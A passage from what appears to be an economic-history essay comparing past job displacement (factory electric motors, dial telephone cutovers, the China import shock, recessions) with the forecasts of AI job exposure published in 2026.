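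It may matter more whether the people who lost work had neighbours in the same position, and whether their families could replace the income. In Lancashire, where machines were attacked in 1779, spinning machines soon created a great deal of well-paid weaving work for men, and a household that lost a wife's earnings might gain more from the husband's loom. That could explain why the attacks did not grow into a general revolt. Similarly, in the Swing riots, machines led to less trouble close to industrial towns.

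This explanation works less well for East Anglia and the West Country, which lost their spinning and did not get the mills. Spinning was only part of a family's income there, and it shrank gradually, so there may never have been a single bad winter to bring people together. Nobody has the data to settle this, which would require a map of lost spinning work as detailed as Caprettini and Voth's map of threshing machines and a better record of eighteenth-century riots. Their newspaper search found only 69 attacks on machines between 1758 and 1829, a period that includes the Lancashire attacks and the Luddites, and they warn that the count may be too low.

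The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the loss was easy to forget later because scattered work by women left few records, even though people at the time saw it and some fought it. Workers also got little help. After the 1780 inquiry the government did nothing for the spinners, and in the 1830s it reformed poor relief in the hope that the poor would marry later and have fewer children. The Swing rioters won no protection for their winter work either, but other researchers cited by Caprettini and Voth connect the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which began to widen the right to vote.

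## Electric motors and dial telephones in the United States, 1880 to 1940

Between 1880 and 1940, American factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, and telephone companies began replacing operators with automatic switches. Motors had a much larger effect on the economy, but they spread over half a century, and productivity growth did not rise until around 1919. The change to automatic switching took only minutes in most towns, and the local newspaper reported the date, but neither technology had a single memorable date for the country as a whole.

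### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how the engine turned iron or steel line shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The overhead shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

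Manufacturers first used electric motors in 1883, and at first they only replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts, using electricity from a dam upriver. This gave the owners cheap power from a distance but left the factory floor unchanged.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted what engineers called group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had a short shaft and its own motor. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in some 40 workshops. One workshop could now close for the night while another kept running, and the shafts no longer had to line up with a central engine.

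The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines because it needed so many motors. A motor serving a group only had to supply the group's average load plus a margin, since the machines rarely all ran at heavy load at once, while a motor serving one machine had to supply that machine's heaviest load. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and it became the usual method only in the 1920s.

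Devine's longer 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives electricity's share of the horsepower that drove factory machines.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 |
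| 1939 | 86% | 8% | 376 (in 1937) |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 53%, but output per hour grew only 1.2% a year. In the 1920s, output per hour grew about 5.6% a year. Devine's own summary gives a smaller increase, from 1.3% a year before 1919 to 3.1% after, because the later average runs to 1953 and includes slower periods. Most of the observations are ten years apart, so the faster growth may have begun a few years before or after 1919, and there are too few observations for a formal statistical test of whether the growth rate changed.

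The later shares somewhat overstate how much of the work electricity did, because a factory that changed to unit drive installed several times more motor capacity for the same job. From 1899 to 1919, manufacturers mostly added motors without reducing their stock of steam engines. Steam engines connected directly to machinery supplied 8.0 million horsepower in 1899, 12.0 million in 1909 and 11.5 million in 1919, and the stock fell sharply only in the 1920s. A Maine shoe factory was still using an electric motor to turn line shafts in the early 1960s.

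### Why the gains came late

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this delay famous in a 1990 article that compared the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. He wanted to explain why computers had by then done little for measured productivity. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David pointed out that in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. An earlier version of the argument, David's *Computer and Dynamo*, called both machines "general purpose engines". Economists now call them general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions.

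An owner who simply swapped an engine for a motor had little to gain. According to Devine, fuel for driving machinery usually made up 0.5% to 3% of total production costs, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. Even a factory at the top of both ranges would have cut its total costs by only about 1%.

The large gains came from running the factory differently. Without shafts, managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. The clear space overhead could hold cranes, skylights and better lamps. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. Operators could also control a machine's speed more precisely, because belts no longer slipped.

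In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers who changed to electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same space, machinery and workers. Crocker was summarising reports from enthusiastic early adopters, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But even a third of the reported gain would have been worth many times the saving on fuel.

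Factories needed much more than a motor to achieve those gains. As History News Network explains, steam-powered factories stood on many floors around a central engine, and few owners would write off a sound building or engine early. Machine tools were another obstacle, because in 1901 most makers still designed them for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors only as a trend.

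Factories also needed electricity. In 1909, 64% of their motor capacity ran on power they generated themselves, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on power from electric utilities. Some utilities also helped with the engineering. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free. Utilities had most success with firms that were putting up new buildings, so the pace of electrification depended partly on how quickly new factories opened and old equipment wore out.

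It is less certain how much of the surge in the 1920s was due to motors. Nobody collected statistics on which factories used which kind of drive, so Devine inferred the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities. Other things were changing at the same time. Devine's 1982 report also discusses the historian Alfred Chandler, who credited salaried managers with coordinating production better. The report gives the example of Ford, which in the early 1920s cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by taking over mines, ships and railways. The First World War and the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 also reduced the flow of workers from Europe, which gave employers another reason to save labour.

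David and Wright later refined David's account in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), linking the surge to a new way of organising factories that saved fixed capital as well as labour across a wide range of manufacturing. Devine's figures support the point about capital, since output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919 but then rose by half in ten years. If employers had raised output per worker only by buying more machines, output per unit of capital should have kept falling. The rise suggests that they were using their capital better. Reorganising factories around electric motors would have that effect, but better management would too.

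In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) questioned that label and tested it with historical patent citations. Their question matters more for theories of how inventions lead to other inventions than for explaining the delay in the factories, which had more to do with buildings, tools and power supply.

### Operators and the cutover

In early telephone networks, every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, where an operator connected each call by plugging wires into the right sockets. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) that the operators' work grew faster than the number of telephones, because each new subscriber could call all the others. An exchange with 1,000 lines has about half a million possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 lines, roughly the maximum for one exchange, has about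 50 million.

By 1910 nearly all telephone operators were women, most of them young, white and American-born. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Many stayed only briefly, with turnover as high as 40% a year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

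Each turn of a telephone dial sends a burst of electrical pulses to the exchange, where they move switches to complete the circuit, a job operators had done by hand. Inventors had working versions by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not begin to install them until 1919. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that AT&T had to adapt its organisation and the new machines to each other, much as the factories did, because nearly every other activity in its business had developed around the operators. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved.

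Preparing an exchange took two or three years. The telephone company had to get approval from regulators, set up the equipment, distribute dial telephones, and draw up new numbers and directories. The cutover, when workers cut the wires from the old switchboard and connected them to the machines, took only a few minutes.

Moving subscribers across one by one would have been awkward, because each line ended either at the switchboard or at the machine, and a call between the two would still have needed an operator. A new directory would also have been of little use until everyone's new number worked. Large cities did change gradually, but one exchange at a time. Operators continued to serve subscribers who still had manual telephones and to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

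### Before and after the cutover

Similar towns switched to dial telephones at very different times, which lets researchers measure the effects of the switch. Lawrence, Massachusetts, had its cutover in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not have one until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers from AT&T's records and a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and counted workers in the full US censuses from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the 1940 census.

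The basic calculation subtracts one change from another:

effect of the cutover = (change in cities with a cutover) − (change over the same years in cities without one)

Suppose operators fall from 4% to 2% of young working women in cities with a cutover, and from 4% to 3.5% in the others. The general trend would account for half a percentage point, and the cutover for the other 1.5 points. This comparison is fair only if the two groups of cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. AT&T tended to convert larger cities first, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for city size separately in each census year. They also found no systematic difference in employment trends in the decades before the cutovers.

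A census every ten years cannot show what happened in any one city in the months after its cutover. But some cities changed one year before a census and others nine years before, so the researchers could order them by time since the cutover and trace how employment changed. The number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50% to 80% and did not recover.

These jobs made up about 2% of employment among young women in the group. Because turnover was so fast, their loss may have closed off an entry-level job to as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the largest cohorts. Turnover also meant that much of the loss fell on women whom the telephone company never hired. If 40% of operators left each year, a company that hired no replacements would lose 64% of its staff in two years without dismissing anyone. In practice, companies could not rely on departures alone, because an exchange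 needed a full staff until the day it switched to dial service.

The women already at the switchboards did worse than those who came after them. They are difficult to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and family circumstances, in cities with and without cutovers.

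Operators whose city had a cutover were eight percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would have held without the cutover. Most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, so the heaviest losses fell on the minority who would have made it a career. This turnover is also why the reduction was only eight points when the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%.

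In 1933 Ethel Best reported a similar pattern in a survey for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, which covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs in other industries, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27 had neither kind of job. Many of the women were unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

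Young women who reached working age after a cutover were about as likely to have a job as those before them. The estimated change in their employment rate is 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. Cutovers eliminated operator jobs for about 0.66% of all young women in the group. A fall of that size is within the range, so the employment rate alone cannot rule out that each lost job left one more young woman without work.

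The growth of other jobs is better evidence that most of them found different work. Among young women who worked, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often took office jobs at similar pay, while teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, though they could have missed a change of up to 10%.

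Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer needed. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the local exchange for staff. Cheaper telephone calls probably do not explain the new jobs, because charges usually rose after a cutover.

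The recovery also depended on the local economy. Employment among young women did fall after cutovers in the cities where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe. Young women also fared worse in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men.

### Hundreds of local dates and no national one

Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 cities that had a cutover to dial before the census of April 1940, or roughly 33 a year from 1919. In AT&T's system, 32% of telephones were dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the company did not finish converting until 1978. Telephone use was growing so fast that the national number of operators kept rising long after the first cities had lost most of theirs.

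| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Of whom white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | Operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 41,000 |

The number of telephone operators across all industries fell by only about 5% in the 1930s, because hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards. The number of young women in the telephone industry fell by about 61% in the same decade, partly because of the Depression. As with hand spinning, the loss was concentrated in one age group and one sex, and most of it did not show in a count of the whole occupation.

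Local people did notice the cutovers. Newspapers reported nearly all of them, because readers needed to know when to start dialling and were curious about the machines and the displaced operators. Best described these women as a "large enough group to be of public interest", and telephone companies asked local businesses to help find them work. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that people in the 1920s and 1930s also feared the lost openings would never come back.

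A cutover nearly met Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but only within the town where it happened. It was sudden and rare, it harmed an identifiable group, and everyone there learned of it at about the same time. The next town might not have its own cutover for another ten years, so the whole country never had reason to pay attention at once.

Factory motors attracted less public notice, at least as a threat to jobs. Engineers debated group drive and unit drive at technical meetings from the 1890s, and still disagreed in 1926. Factory workers would have noticed the better light and the missing belts. The surge in productivity was much harder to see. Devine dated it using figures from a book that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961.

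### What made one change abrupt and the other gradual

A factory could run steam engines and electric motors in the same building for years, so its owner could convert one workshop at a time. Mixing manual and dial service within one telephone exchange was impractical, so each exchange had to change abruptly. Different exchanges could use different systems as long as operators remained to connect them, so the national network changed slowly, for much the same reason that factories did. A change is likely to be abrupt only within the unit that cannot run both systems, whether a single machine, a town or a whole country.

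How suddenly a technology takes over also depends on how many people one decision covers. Each factory owner decided only for their own plant, and could wait until a building or an engine wore out. In most towns a single telephone company decided for every subscriber, so nobody could choose to keep the operator. But AT&T left the timing to the managers of about two dozen regional companies, which helps to explain why Lawrence and Lowell changed 14 years apart. AT&T expected automatic equipment to replace up to 80% of operators in large cities. If it had been able to make a cut of that size nationwide in 1920, about 108,000 jobs would have disappeared at once, or about 1.6% of all women's employment.

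Both technologies required a great deal of rebuilding, but at different stages. A manufacturer could start using a motor straight away, then wait decades for the buildings and machine tools that made it most valuable. The telephone company did most of its rebuilding before the cutover, so the new system could take over local calls, and most of the operators' work, from the first minute. Slow progress beforehand was a poor guide to the speed of the final change. AT&T had been experimenting with automatic equipment for 22 years before the cutover in Lawrence, which took local calls away from the operators within a few minutes.

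## Chinese import competition after 2001, and whether exposure to AI is as concentrated

Yearly US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in constant prices, according to *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013). Most of the increase came after 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American factories that made furniture, toys, clothes and electronics closed or cut jobs. Economists call this the China shock, and it has become the usual comparison for job losses concentrated in a few places.

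Most workers who lost their jobs in the China shock did so because factories abroad made the same goods more cheaply, not because a machine had taken over their tasks. Economists use the shock as a yardstick partly because trade records show what arrived, when, and in which industry, while nobody keeps such a record for a technology. The damage was also unusually concentrated and long-lasting. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) compared the shock with the spread of computers over the same years and found that areas competing with Chinese imports lost jobs overall, while areas with a lot of routine work that computers could do had no overall fall in employment. That difference is a reason to be careful about applying the China shock to AI.

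### Assigning imports to places

Trade statistics show which goods come from China, but not which American towns lose sales to them. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated this from where each industry's jobs had been beforehand. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and calculated for each one:

import growth per worker = sum over all industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ number of workers in the zone

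Suppose a zone has 50,000 workers and 1% of all US furniture jobs, and furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion in a decade. The zone's share of the growth is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker. A zone with no furniture jobs has no share, even if everyone there buys Chinese furniture.

A zone's exposure, meaning how much of its activity the imports could affect, depended mostly on which goods it made. The share of jobs in manufacturing explains less than a quarter of the differences in exposure between zones. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least.

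A plain comparison of imports and jobs would understate the harm, because when Americans buy more furniture, both imports and local furniture jobs can grow. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each zone's import growth from China's sales to eight other rich countries, which depended mainly on China's growing capacity to export. These sales served as an instrumental variable, like the soil types in the study of threshing machines. They also found no clear sign that the zones later exposed to Chinese competition had already been losing factory jobs faster in the 1970s and 1980s.

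Each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age adults in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing jobs could be expected to fall by 4.5% more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The employment rate fell by 0.8 percentage points more and average weekly earnings by 0.8% more. Few people in the more exposed zones got help from the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade. The extra spending on disability insurance was more than thirty times the extra spending on that programme.

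### Places recovered, but many workers did not

China's share of world manufacturing exports stopped rising quickly around 2010, so economists could study what happened after competition stopped intensifying so fast. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the damage was still there in 2019. About 86% of the loss in manufacturing employment showed up as a lower overall employment rate, which means few people had found other work. Only immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39 had left the affected areas in noticeable numbers.

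A later paper, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), uses records that follow individual workers and finds a more complicated result. The table, based on that paper, shows how a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average fared relative to an average one. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
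|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults in work (points) | −1.4 | just over −1 |

By 2019 the exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but their populations had also grown faster, and a smaller share of their adults were working. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These jobs went largely to people who had not worked in the factories, including immigrants and young people in their first jobs. The former factory workers were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move away.

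The same split had appeared between displaced telephone operators and the young women who came after them. Most of the people harmed by the China shock were still living in the same places and earning less than they would have without it, even when, some time in the 2010s, local job counts would have suggested that the shock was over.

### A change in tariff policy with an exact date

US manufacturing employment stayed around 18 million from 1965 to 2000, then fell 18% between March 2001 and March 2007. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, trace much of this drop to a vote in Congress in October 2000.

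In October 2000 Congress made the ordinary low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, with effect from China's entry to the WTO. These rates had applied since 1980, but only under a waiver that needed renewing each year. Without it, the average tariff in 1999 would have jumped from 4% to 37%, and the tariff on toys to 70%. The House of Representatives voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to end the waiver, and three times voted to do so, but the Senate blocked it. A company that moved production to China therefore risked having its goods priced out of the American market a year later. Making the rates permanent removed that risk without changing the tariffs that anyone was paying.

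Pierce and Schott measured each industry's exposure as the gap between the high tariff rate and the low one. Most of the variation in this gap came from tariffs that Congress had set in 1930, so nobody could have chosen them to protect industries that were shrinking in 2001. An industry at the 75th percentile of the gap lost roughly 8% more of its jobs than one at the 25th percentile. The European Union had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980, and its industries showed no such pattern after 2000.

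This date is more exact than historians can give for most economic changes, but it marks when the shock accelerated, not when it began. Autor and colleagues start the shock in 1992, when China's leader Deng Xiaoping extended his reforms to foreign trade and investment, and they estimate that it had already eliminated over half a million factory jobs by 2000. Machines also played some part in the job losses. The American plants that survived the policy change moved towards production that needed fewer workers.

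### How many jobs were lost

The 2013 paper gives two estimates of the national loss. The larger is about 3.2 million jobs, or 44% of the fall in manufacturing's share of employment between 1990 and 2007. It assumes that all the growth in imports did as much harm as the part that came from changes in China. The economists preferred a more cautious estimate of 1.53 million jobs, or 21% of the decline, which counts only the 48% of the variation in imports that they could attribute to China itself. News reports sometimes use higher figures. *‘The gains will be substantial’*, a Fortune article (Rogelberg, 2026), attributes 59.3% of the factory jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to China.

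All these totals assume that what happens in one zone doesn't affect the others, which the method cannot test. Comparing zones shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, but not what happened to the country as a whole. If workers or orders moved from a shrinking zone to a growing one, the gap between the two would be larger than the national loss. Ugolini and Verma (2025) model these links between regions and industries, and find that including them reduces the estimated effect. Losses can also spread from a closed factory to its suppliers in another state, so the correction could in principle have raised the estimate.

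Other economists accept the job losses but weigh them against the benefit of cheaper goods. Models of the whole economy generally show that the United States gained slightly from trade with China. Autor and colleagues do not dispute this, but they measured regional income differences four times as large as those models predict. They conclude that many zones ended up poorer, even with generous estimates of how much shoppers saved.

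### Ten years to recognise the damage

A draft of *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2011) is dated August 2011, almost ten years after China joined the WTO. By then the shock had already peaked. Pierce and Schott (2012) first posted their paper in December 2012, twelve years after the vote they studied.

The growth of trade was publicly known, and there were many other signs to notice. A commission that Congress set up to follow the effects of the vote reported that more than eighty companies announced moves to China between October 2000 and April 2001, with the monthly number rising from two to nineteen. Earlier research had shown that workers who lost their jobs in mass lay-offs often earned less for the rest of their careers, and that less educated people seldom left a declining area.

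Economists missed the damage largely because they expected the losses to spread out. In the standard theory, a laid-off furniture worker in North Carolina moves to another industry or state, and pay falls slightly for less educated workers everywhere. "I missed it," said Adam Ozimek, who was a graduate student at the time and is now chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. He was speaking in *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of The New Bazaar, a podcast the think tank sponsors. He recalls that Paul Krugman, a leading authority on trade and geography, had expected wider pay gaps, and that few people expected whole towns to be out of work.

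National statistics also gave little warning. The Group estimates that the China shock eliminated one to two million jobs, while ordinary lay-offs and closures eliminate about 30 million a year. Spread over 1991 to 2007, the China shock would have added less than half of one percent to the yearly total. Because the losses were concentrated, people in the affected towns could see the closures long before experts agreed on the cause, but the harm was harder to see in the averages that economists watched.

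### A flat map of exposure to AI

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026, Ozimek and two colleagues argue that some economists and journalists are wrong to expect AI to do to office workers what Chinese imports did to factory workers.

Between 1991 and 2007, 82% of American workers were in industries where imports from China did not rise as a share of the industry's output. Another 14% were in industries where the share rose by less than 15 percentage points. The remaining 5%, about six million people, worked in industries where the rise was larger, reaching 70 points in toys and sporting goods and 77 in footwear.

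For AI, the Group used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024. Human experts and the language model GPT-4 had rated each task on whether AI with suitable software could at least halve the time it takes. Nobody knows how many such tasks a job can contain before the worker is at risk, so the Group tried several cut-offs. Less than 1% of workers are in occupations where 90% of the tasks meet this standard, and 27% are in occupations where half do.

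Exposure to AI is much less geographically concentrated than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had on average 5.8 times the exposure of a typical zone, and the next forty had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the typical exposure. Most of the workers hit hardest by Chinese imports had no education beyond high school, while most of those exposed to AI have a degree, whichever cut-off the Group used. The difference in education matters because the lasting losses from the China shock fell on low earners. Over 16 years, poorly paid workers in the most exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' pay, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Raleigh and San Jose were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports, but Ozimek says they recovered well because they had so many educated workers.

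### The case for a "wired belt"

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, expects the opposite. His research centre, Digital Planet, published an index of AI job risk in March 2026. The centre's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* projects that AI will eliminate 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The projection doesn't count any new jobs that AI creates.

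The places with the highest projected losses are centres of technology, government and research, including San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle and Boston. Smaller university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor also rank high. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Chakravorti as saying that 14 such areas face 3.6 times the job losses of traditional manufacturing areas. He calls them the "wired belt", and expects their residents to become a formidable political movement because they write well and know how to reach their member of Congress.

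If he is right, San Jose will have ranked near the top of both lists, and Washington will have gone from one of the least exposed large cities to one of the most exposed.

### Why the two maps differ

Part of the disagreement is over what to compare the most exposed places with. The Group divides their exposure by the average, while Chakravorti divides it by that of a low-risk group, which always gives a bigger number. In Digital Planet's figures, the District of Columbia has the highest risk of any state or district, at 11.3% of jobs, and the national average is about 6.2%. The ratio of 1.8 is higher than the Group's estimate for AI but far below 5.8, although a comparison by commuting zone might give a somewhat higher figure.

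The rest comes from what each side measures. The Group's ratings cover everything AI might do, and there are people doing paperwork everywhere. Digital Planet starts from what people already use AI for. As Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* explains, the researchers took records of conversations with two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and worked out which kinds of task people were handing over. They then:

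1. assumed that AI already does 25% of the work in the most affected tasks, and scaled all the others to match;
2. moved every task forward along the same S-shaped curve, so that one at 1% today reaches 60%, one at 10% reaches 94%, and one at zero stays there;
3. converted the automated tasks into lost jobs, using a relationship that Autor and Neil Thompson had found in past decades, and reduced the result for physical work.

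Programmers, writers and analysts were early users of AI, so the index assigns them the highest losses, and they tend to live in the same cities. The 25% and the distance each task moves along the curve are both assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that they have no fixed way to convert that distance into years, so the projection of two to five years is much less certain than it looks.

The Group's measure has a different weakness, in that it compares where Chinese imports actually had an effect with where AI might have one. Potential exposure is nearly always more evenly spread than the eventual damage. A 1990 map that treated every factory job as equally at risk would also have looked fairly even, since manufacturing made up 27% of working hours in the third of zones with the most manufacturing and 12% in the third with the least. The extreme concentration appeared only when it became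 clear which industries China would take over. Ozimek agreed when Cardiff Garcia, the host of The New Bazaar, suggested that the AI figures were guesswork.

AI could also hit a few occupations hard without singling out any region. Digital Planet expects half of the losses to come from 26 occupations. Autor, quoted by Rogelberg, does not think AI will repeat the China shock, because he expects it to affect particular functions within jobs rather than particular industries or regions. But he does expect it to displace workers, possibly on a larger scale. The Group's map is fairly good evidence that AI will not produce many places like Hickory, the North Carolina furniture district, but because it maps places, it cannot show what will happen to occupations such as translators or junior programmers.

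### Speed, scale and resilience

The worst-hit places could suffer as much from AI as factory towns did from Chinese imports, even though the ratio is lower. If the average zone resembled the country, about 5% of its workers were highly exposed to China, and the most exposed zones had 5.8 times that share, or 29%. At the Group's broadest cut-off for AI, the average is 27%, and the most exposed zones would have 1.2 times that, or 32%. But with AI, everywhere else would be nearly as exposed, so workers would have fewer healthy local economies to move to.

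How fast AI displaces people could matter much more than where they live. The two million jobs lost in the China shock were about 1.7% of the American total in the early 1990s. If losses were proportional to exposure, the ten worst-hit zones lost almost 10% of their jobs over 16 years, or 0.6% a year. Under Digital Planet's central projection, spread over five years, the average American place would lose 1.2% of its jobs a year, twice the rate in those zones. Under its lowest projection, it would lose less than 0.4% a year. Neither map can be used to predict that speed.

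The Group considers a faster and larger shock but thinks it unlikely, because data centres take time to build and computing equipment is already getting more expensive. Both constraints would slow AI down, though less so if each task came to need less computing. The Group also points out that interest rate cuts can help a whole country in a slump but do little for a single town, so they would be more useful against a dispersed shock. But they work by getting people to spend more, and they would not help a worker whose skills employers everywhere had stopped paying for.

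The same doubt applies to the idea that educated workers will cope. Garcia asked whether the past was a good guide when AI is aimed at these workers in particular. Ozimek replied that graduates had also done better in the Great Recession and in the decline of coal, and that the most educated third of workers have almost always had lower unemployment since 1940. But for most of that period, employers wanted more and more graduates. An engineer in San Jose who lost a job to Chinese competition could find another because other companies still needed engineers.

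## Recessions and the 2020 pandemic as triggers of sudden change

American factories began losing jobs to China much faster in 2001, the year a recession also began. Slow technological changes may likewise speed up and do most of their damage during recessions. An outside event can also push people to use a technology they had neglected for years, as the pandemic did with remote work in 2020.

### Routine jobs disappear around recessions

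In a 2012 working paper, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied when routine jobs disappear. They counted a job as routine if it consisted mainly of following well-defined instructions and procedures. They included office and sales staff, who do routine mental work, and machine operators, assemblers and mechanics, who do routine manual work. They excluded managers and professionals, whose work requires more judgement, and cleaners, carers and other service workers, who have to adapt to people and places.

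Jaimovich and Siu found that 92% of the routine jobs lost in the United States since the mid-1980s disappeared within twelve months of an official recession. The three recessions in that period lasted 34 months in all by NBER's dates. Even with a year added before and after each, they cover only about a third of the months from 1985 to 2012.

Many jobs disappear in any recession, but before the mid-1980s routine jobs came back when the economy recovered, and since then they mostly have not. A likely explanation is that employers put off reorganising while business is good, because it interrupts production and means dismissing people. In a slump they have less production to lose and are cutting staff anyway. When orders return, they buy software or machinery instead of rehiring.

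The same total job loss is much harder on workers when it is clustered in a short period. Suppose an occupation of a million people shrinks by 100,000 over ten years. At an even pace, it loses 10,000 jobs a year, which retirements might cover. If 92% of the loss falls in two years, it loses 46,000 jobs a year during that period, when few other employers are hiring.

The 92% figure shows when the jobs disappeared but gives little evidence of why. Factories and building sites employ many routine workers and shrink in every recession, regardless of the technology available. The period around the 2001 recession also includes part of the China shock, which eliminated many of the same kinds of job.

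Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for more direct evidence in job advertisements. They found that employers raised their skill requirements more in metropolitan areas that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 had hit harder. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015 and went together with more investment in equipment, both in the same areas and at the same firms. This suggests that employers were not just being choosy because many people needed work.

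The effect was strongest in routine mental work such as office jobs, where wages also rose relative to other jobs. Employers who were only taking advantage of desperate applicants would have had no reason to pay more, so the wage increase fits better with new technology that needed more skilled people to run it. A summary by the Upjohn Institute, *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, quotes the economists' warning that many workers' skills lose value at the same time. Gradual change would also require retraining, but for far fewer people at once.

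### Why other countries look different

If technology explains why routine jobs stopped coming back, they should also have stopped coming back in other rich countries, which could buy the same machines and software. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is modern technology responsible for jobless recoveries?*, tested this with data on 28 industries and 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They found that output recovered more slowly after the recent recessions, but employment did not. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did not regain jobs more slowly than others.

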